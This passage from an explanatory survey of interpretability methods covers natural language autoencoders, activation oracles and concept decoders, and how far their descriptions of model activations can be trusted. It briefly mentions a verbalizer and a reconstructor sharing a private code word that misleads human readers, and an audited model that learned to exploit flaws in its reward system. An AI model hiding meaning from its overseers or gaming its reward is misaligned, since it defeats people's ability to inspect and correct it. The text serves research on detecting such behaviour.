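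The vector $\mathbf{h}$ is the whole activation at one token, not a direction from a dictionary, so it mixes everything the model represents there. In the earlier example, features 7, 40 and 912 contributed 6.0, 2.5 and 1.1 to the vector at "integral". If their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, feature 912 accounts for $1.21/43.46$, or under 3%, of their combined squared length. A description that omits it therefore loses very little reward. A researcher can use an NLA to learn what the model is representing at a token, but the NLA doesn't provide a corrected label for feature 912.

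### What reconstruction guarantees

A low error means that the text contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to recover most of the vector, but the text does not have to be true or even readable. If training led the two models to use "river" as a code word for legal documents, reconstruction would work but a human reader would be misled. Šekrst and Geld's central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a sentence can pick out the right activation while wrongly describing what that activation does.

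Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be meaningful. In early runs without the supervised start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a different check. It scores the same descriptions with a reconstructor that did not train alongside the verbalizer and so can't share a private code with it.

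False statements are a more common problem than codes. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Broad claims about a passage's theme were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

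In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to predicting a single vector. Suppose the activations that fit one description are −1 or 1 equally often, while those that fit another are 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or 2 an eighth of the time each. Both have a mean of 0, and predicting that mean gives an expected squared error of 1, so the two descriptions earn the same reward even though they describe different situations. Their method, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for how probable it makes the actual activation. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims and bad writing.

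### Predicting text and answering questions

Two other methods also read whole activations, but they learn by predicting text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a model to answer questions about one or more activations. Its million or so training examples are of three kinds:

- questions about an instruction in the target model's prompt, such as what tone the assistant takes
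- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- requests for the 1 to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations

The first two kinds need answers from existing datasets, while the third can use any text.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding SAE features to the training, using descriptions that GPT-5 mini had scored above 80% on detection. They turned 45,000 descriptions into 180,000 yes-or-no questions. In a separate task, the oracle had to predict the five contexts that activate a feature most, a target that comes from measured activations instead of a label. The oracle became much better at describing SAE features, but its descriptions did not beat those GPT-5 mini produced from activating contexts. Gains elsewhere were small and inconsistent, and the researchers left SAE features out of the final version.

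In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) put a bottleneck between the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the decoder that interprets them. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder receives the concepts for 16 tokens of web text and predicts the next 16 tokens. They train the encoder and decoder together, so the concepts must carry information that helps with prediction. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user.

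| Method | Input | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | One decoder direction | Matching a label, then activating the feature |
| Natural language autoencoder | One whole activation | Rebuilding the activation |
| Activation Oracle | One or more activations | Correct answers and nearby tokens |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Active concepts from several tokens | The tokens that follow, then correct answers |

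The bottleneck lets researchers check which concepts were available for an answer, but the concepts still need labels. Huang, Choi and colleagues label each concept from the contexts that activate it, using the method that Choi and colleagues developed for neurons. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept whose description mentions legal contexts was highly active, and the researchers treat this as supporting evidence. But the same description begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may be responding to punctuation instead. Measuring how often it is highly active on harmless requests would help settle this.

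Early in training, the concepts were easier to describe than SAE features, but they stopped improving at around 100 million tokens. SAEs with 50 active features then overtook them, which suggests that predicting text is not yet a better way to build a dictionary than training an SAE.

### Restating the input

A description of a whole activation can be accurate but contain no information beyond the text the target model was reading. To test whether a verbalizer could rely on recovered text, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from activations. An ordinary Llama model then used the reconstructed text to do their six tasks, such as naming a country's currency. It averaged 64%, the same as the verbalizer.

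They also built a test in which the input doesn't contain the answer. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, gave it only a person's name, and had the verbalizer answer questions about that person from the target's activations. When the biographies followed cultural stereotypes, the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people and to zero when they used invented countries, so the verbalizer had apparently been guessing from the names.

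A low score could also mean that the activations barely contain the facts. In a version with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues raise this possibility in their reply. When they rebuilt the shuffled test, their fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so the knowledge was fragile. Their oracles got about 14% right on open models, compared with 5% without training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

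The stronger evidence comes from models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, so it could not have learned the word from the input or its own weights.

Anthropic's NLAs do not always meet that condition. One audit examined a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward system, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the fictional study that had taught the model about those flaws. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it may have already known about the study. The initial supervised training also encourages the verbalizer to restate the input, because Claude writes the lists used in that training from the text without seeing any activation. The final descriptions sometimes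 quote the input, though they are too short to copy a long input in full.

An intervention provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", a rhyme the model had not yet written. A reader could have guessed this rhyme from the first line, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a rhyme for the mouse version. The description therefore captured something that influences the model's output.

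Huang, Choi and colleagues report two tests of a decoder. In the first, a prompt contained the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut", and the decoder revealed that the model had used it. The decoder could have recovered the shortcut from the prompt. In the second, the researchers added a vector for a concept such as oceans to the activations of the message "Hi." Recovering the text would not help here because the message doesn't mention the concept, but the decoder named it more often than the target model did.

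Training questions can also be chosen to make restating the text less useful. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) split a model's written reasoning in two and train an oracle to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chooses questions that are hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. Replacing the old questions with these raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.44.

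When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, even the original oracle scored 2.1 out of 5 using the last 50 activations, higher than Qwen itself scored with the full text. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.3. The improved oracles still often invent details, but repeated sampling helps identify correct answers. In the secret-word test, single answers were right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94% were right, but only 19% of the cases remained.
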